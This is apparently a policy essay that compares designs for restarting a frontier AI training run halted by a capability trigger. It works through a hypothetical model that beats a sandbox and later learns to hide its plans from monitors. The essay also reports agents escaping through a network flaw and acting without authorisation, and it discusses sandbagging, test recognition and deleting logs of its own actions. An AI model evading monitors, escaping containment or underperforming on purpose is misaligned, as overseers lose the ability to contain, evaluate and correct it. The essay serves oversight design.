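A narrow review gives developers less reason to hide a trigger. This matters more for capabilities than for crashes, because a dangerous skill may go unnoticed until somebody tests for it, and the developer decides how hard to test. If a positive result meant a year's review, a company could choose easier evaluations or postpone them. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra when it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, knowing it would largely control the conditions for restarting. Under a harsher standard, it might have waited for proof. Outside evaluations and protected channels for whistleblowers would make triggers harder to hide. Barnett and colleagues rate both as technically ready, but a government would probably have to require them.

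The best argument against requiring a full new review is that no complete standard exists for developers to meet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. Feakins and colleagues describe the debate over AI safety cases as "nascent". Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI has also called for international standards to define good evidence and set a baseline for safeguards, which implies that developers have not agreed on either. A government that demanded full relicensing now would have to keep training halted while it wrote the rules, or let the developers write them.

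Cause-specific remedy has a milder form of the same problem. Nobody has agreed on how strong a sandbox must be, for example, but two or three such requirements are easier to settle during a halt than a complete set. The lack of a full standard is also a reason to start writing one, and doesn't justify doing without one permanently.

### Why review everything?

One dangerous capability may be a sign of others. A model that finds flaws in well-protected software is probably also good at programming and long-term planning. The same skills could help it sabotage its developer's systems or speed up AI research. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already treats AI self-improvement as a category of dangerous capability, alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Astra became better at attacking software and at controlling its visible reasoning at the same time,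 although one model isn't enough to tell how often such changes occur together.

A developer could test the halted model for every dangerous capability it already tracks, without reopening everything else. That would be much quicker than full relicensing, but it would catch only known dangers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that tests for dangerous capabilities can't account for ways of failing that nobody has thought of. A full review has a somewhat better chance of catching these, because it also examines how the developer trained the model and responded to odd results in earlier tests.

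The other argument for a full review is that the developer approved its safeguards for weaker models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. A sandbox can also become weaker without anyone changing it, because its strength depends on how well the model inside can attack it, and so it can fail earlier than the developer expected.

This argument justifies rechecking every safeguard the run depends on, including those with no known fault, but not reviewing the whole company. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra also covers how the model treats users under 18, which matters for a product release but has little to do with whether a training run can continue safely.

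In the break-even model, a capability trigger probably raises *q*, the chance of a serious fault that is not on the list. But limited access and models that can tell when they are being tested reduce *d*, the extra chance that a full review would find it. There is therefore a strong case for reviewing more than the trigger, but the case for a year-long full review depends on whether reviewers can get reliable evidence.

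### Two designs in between

One compromise is to fix the named problem and then search for related ones. For a capability trigger, "related" can mean at least three things:

- *Other systems with the same safeguard.* If a sandbox is too weak for the halted model, it is too weak wherever the company runs that model or a similar one.
- *Other skills with the same basis.* A model that has become good at attacking software may also have become good at evading the software that monitors it.
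- *Other models that learned from this one.* Developers use models to write training data and to score other models' work, so a fault can spread. OpenAI recommends keeping track of these uses so that a developer can undo the effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, in Chinese.

A wide search can find many problems. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face incident, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. The September search for weaknesses also found a flaw outside the company, in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use, and the tool's maintainers released a corrected version.

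The other compromise is a staged restart, in which the developer trains small models first, then continues the main run in steps. AI Impacts notes that a large run goes better if the developer has done a smaller one first, and suggests raising a limit on training gradually instead of letting it expire. A gradual increase would avoid much of the sudden jump that could follow a halt.

Reviewers then have to decide how large each step may be. The usual measure is *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute as the trigger for a pause because it is easier to measure than capability. They acknowledge that better training methods produce more capability from the same compute, so experts would have to keep revising any limit.

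OpenAI planned in a 2023 draft framework to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. That interval is too long for a half-trained model, whose compute would not double until the end of the run.

If a skill appears only in large models, small runs will not reveal it, so the steps in the main run still matter most.

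### One halted model, four designs

Suppose a company plans a training run of 100 units of compute. At 50 units, it gives the model ten well-protected computer systems to attack. The company's limit is two successful attacks, and the model manages three. The company halts the run, although nobody has been harmed.

Four problems exist or will soon exist, and at first nobody knows about any of them:

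- *The sandbox.* The sandbox for this run can't hold a model with these skills.
- *The second system.* Another research group uses the same kind of sandbox for a similar model.
- *Biology.* The model can also give dangerous help with biological weapons, which the company last tested at 10 units.
- *Concealment.* At about 75 units, the model will learn to hide its plans from the monitors.

The next table shows how each design might handle them. All durations are assumptions and exclude the time spent on training.

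| Design | What the company files | Who checks it | Assumed wait | Problems it would probably find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific remedy | Evidence that the sandbox and monitors can contain this model | The company's safety committee, with an outside team repeating the main tests | 3 weeks | Sandbox |
| Remedy plus search | The same, plus a record of related systems, skills and models | An outside team that chooses where to look | 8 weeks | Sandbox, second system |
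| Full relicensing | A safety case for the whole training operation | A regulator with its own experts | 12 months | Sandbox, second system, biology |
| Staged restart | Evidence about the sandbox, then new test results before each step | The same outside team at every step | 12 weeks | Sandbox, concealment |

The three-week figure matches the time between OpenAI's announcement about Astra and the restart of its largest run. The twelve-month figure depends on the regulator having written its requirements before the halt. Apollo's work at OpenAI gives some idea of the effort involved, since six people will spend four months there assessing four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developer.

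A cause-specific remedy would let the run restart with a better sandbox, but it would miss the second system, where another model could escape the following week. The company could game the review by choosing attacks it knows the new sandbox can withstand. It could also repeat the original test with fewer tools, get a lower score of two, and claim the trigger was a false alarm.

The choice of checker matters most here because the review is so short. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, describes similar internal councils at Google DeepMind. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since proposed having several senior managers review each safety case, any of whom could veto the run. A veto might stop an overconfident research team, but everyone who holds one works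 for a company that wants to restart.

**Remedy plus search** would find the second system because it uses the same sandbox. It could miss the biology problem if the searchers looked only at programming skills. The company could game the search by defining "related" narrowly, perhaps as "sandboxes for cybersecurity training", which might leave out the other group's work. If AI agents did the searching, weak ones would make the company's systems look stronger than they were.

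**Full relicensing** would cover biology even if no one had linked it to the trigger. It would probably miss the concealment problem, because at 50 units the model has not yet learned to hide its plans. A good safety case might predict that the model could learn to do so later, but reviewers couldn't test that prediction. The company could select favourable results for its safety case, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake data. It could also abandon the halted model, go back to a checkpoint from 45 units and continue under a new name. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the halt to every model of similar capability.

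**A staged restart** would begin with three weeks of repairs and three weeks of checks on small models. The company would then train the main model to 55, 65, 80 and 100 units, with a two-week check after each of the first three steps. The repairs and checks would take 3 + 3 + (3 × 2) = 12 weeks. The check at 80 units could find the concealment problem soon after it appeared, while the other designs would let training continue to 100 units. The staged design would miss the biology problem because its checks repeat only the cyber and containment tests.

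The company could exploit the stages by improving its training methods between checks, so that a step from 65 to 80 units added far more capability than the reviewers expected. Repeating the same tests would help the model recognise them, so the reviewers would need new ones each time. The reviewers might also find it harder to refuse the last step after approving all the others.

The two intermediate designs work well together. An eight-week search followed by the small runs and the three checks would take 8 + 3 + 6 = 17 weeks, and would probably find every problem except the biology one. Testing for all the known dangerous capabilities at each step could find that too, but would take longer. The four problems are invented to suit different designs, so we can't tell from the example which design would find the most problems in practice. But no single review at 50 units, however broad, can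 find a skill that first appears at 75.

### Matching the standard to the trigger

A false alarm requires the least repair but perhaps the strongest evidence. A developer that halts because it can't rule out a capability may later show that the capability is absent, much as a drug sponsor can show that its drug did not cause an illness. But a sandbagging model would also score low. One way to check for sandbagging, a method OpenAI included in its 2023 draft, is to give a copy of the model extra training in the dangerous task before testing it. If that copy still fails, and outside testers get the same result, the developer should be able to restart without adding safeguards. OpenAI's doubts about Astra did not turn out to be a false alarm, so an early finding that rests on uncertainty still warrants a real halt.

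For a local security failure, fixing the cause and searching for similar weaknesses is usually enough. The September agent got out through one error in how OpenAI had configured its network, so there was a specific fault to repair and a clear idea of what similar errors would look like. The repair should also cover how staff respond when a barrier fails. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (in Chinese) reports that after staff took hours to stop that run, OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. If the search finds the same weakness almost everywhere, the failure was not local, and the review should widen.

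Unexplained behaviour is harder, because a developer can't fix a cause it hasn't found. Suppose a model begins deleting records of its own actions for unknown reasons. Blocking its access to the records would stop the deletions but wouldn't fix whatever in its training led to them. The developer could try to reproduce the behaviour in small, isolated runs, changing one part of the training at a time. If it finds the cause, it can return to a cause-specific remedy with a search. Otherwise, it should probably have to give up the model or submit to a review close to full relicensing, since it can't tell how far the problem extends.

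When several developers are about to reach the same capability, they would do better to agree on the restart standard before anyone has to halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something like this on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on measures of progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

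OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. InfoCom reports that Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. A developer could therefore cross a shared threshold while reporting that it had not.

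The main arguments for letting one developer's clearance free the others are that it would be fairer and save time. In a coordinated pause, the others are waiting for someone else's repairs, and each would otherwise have to work out the same safeguards separately.

But a clearance covers a particular model in a particular set of systems. A second company may have a weaker sandbox, slower staff or a model more likely to break rules, and the first company's test results don't measure any of these. Similarly, the grounded 737-9s shared one inspection method, but each aircraft had to pass its own inspection.

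The same split would work for AI. The first developer to restart would publish its tests and describe the safeguards that passed, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Other developers could use that work, but each would have to show that its own model and systems met the standard. If two companies used identical sandbox software, reviewers could accept the earlier examination and check only how the second company had installed the software.

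The first developer to be reviewed would pay most of the cost of working out the standard, and its rivals would benefit. If its clearance automatically let the others restart too, each company would have a reason to wait for another to go first. Sharing the cost of the first review would reduce that problem. Separate clearances would also tend to stagger the restarts, so if a safeguard failed at the first company, the others could be warned before they resumed.
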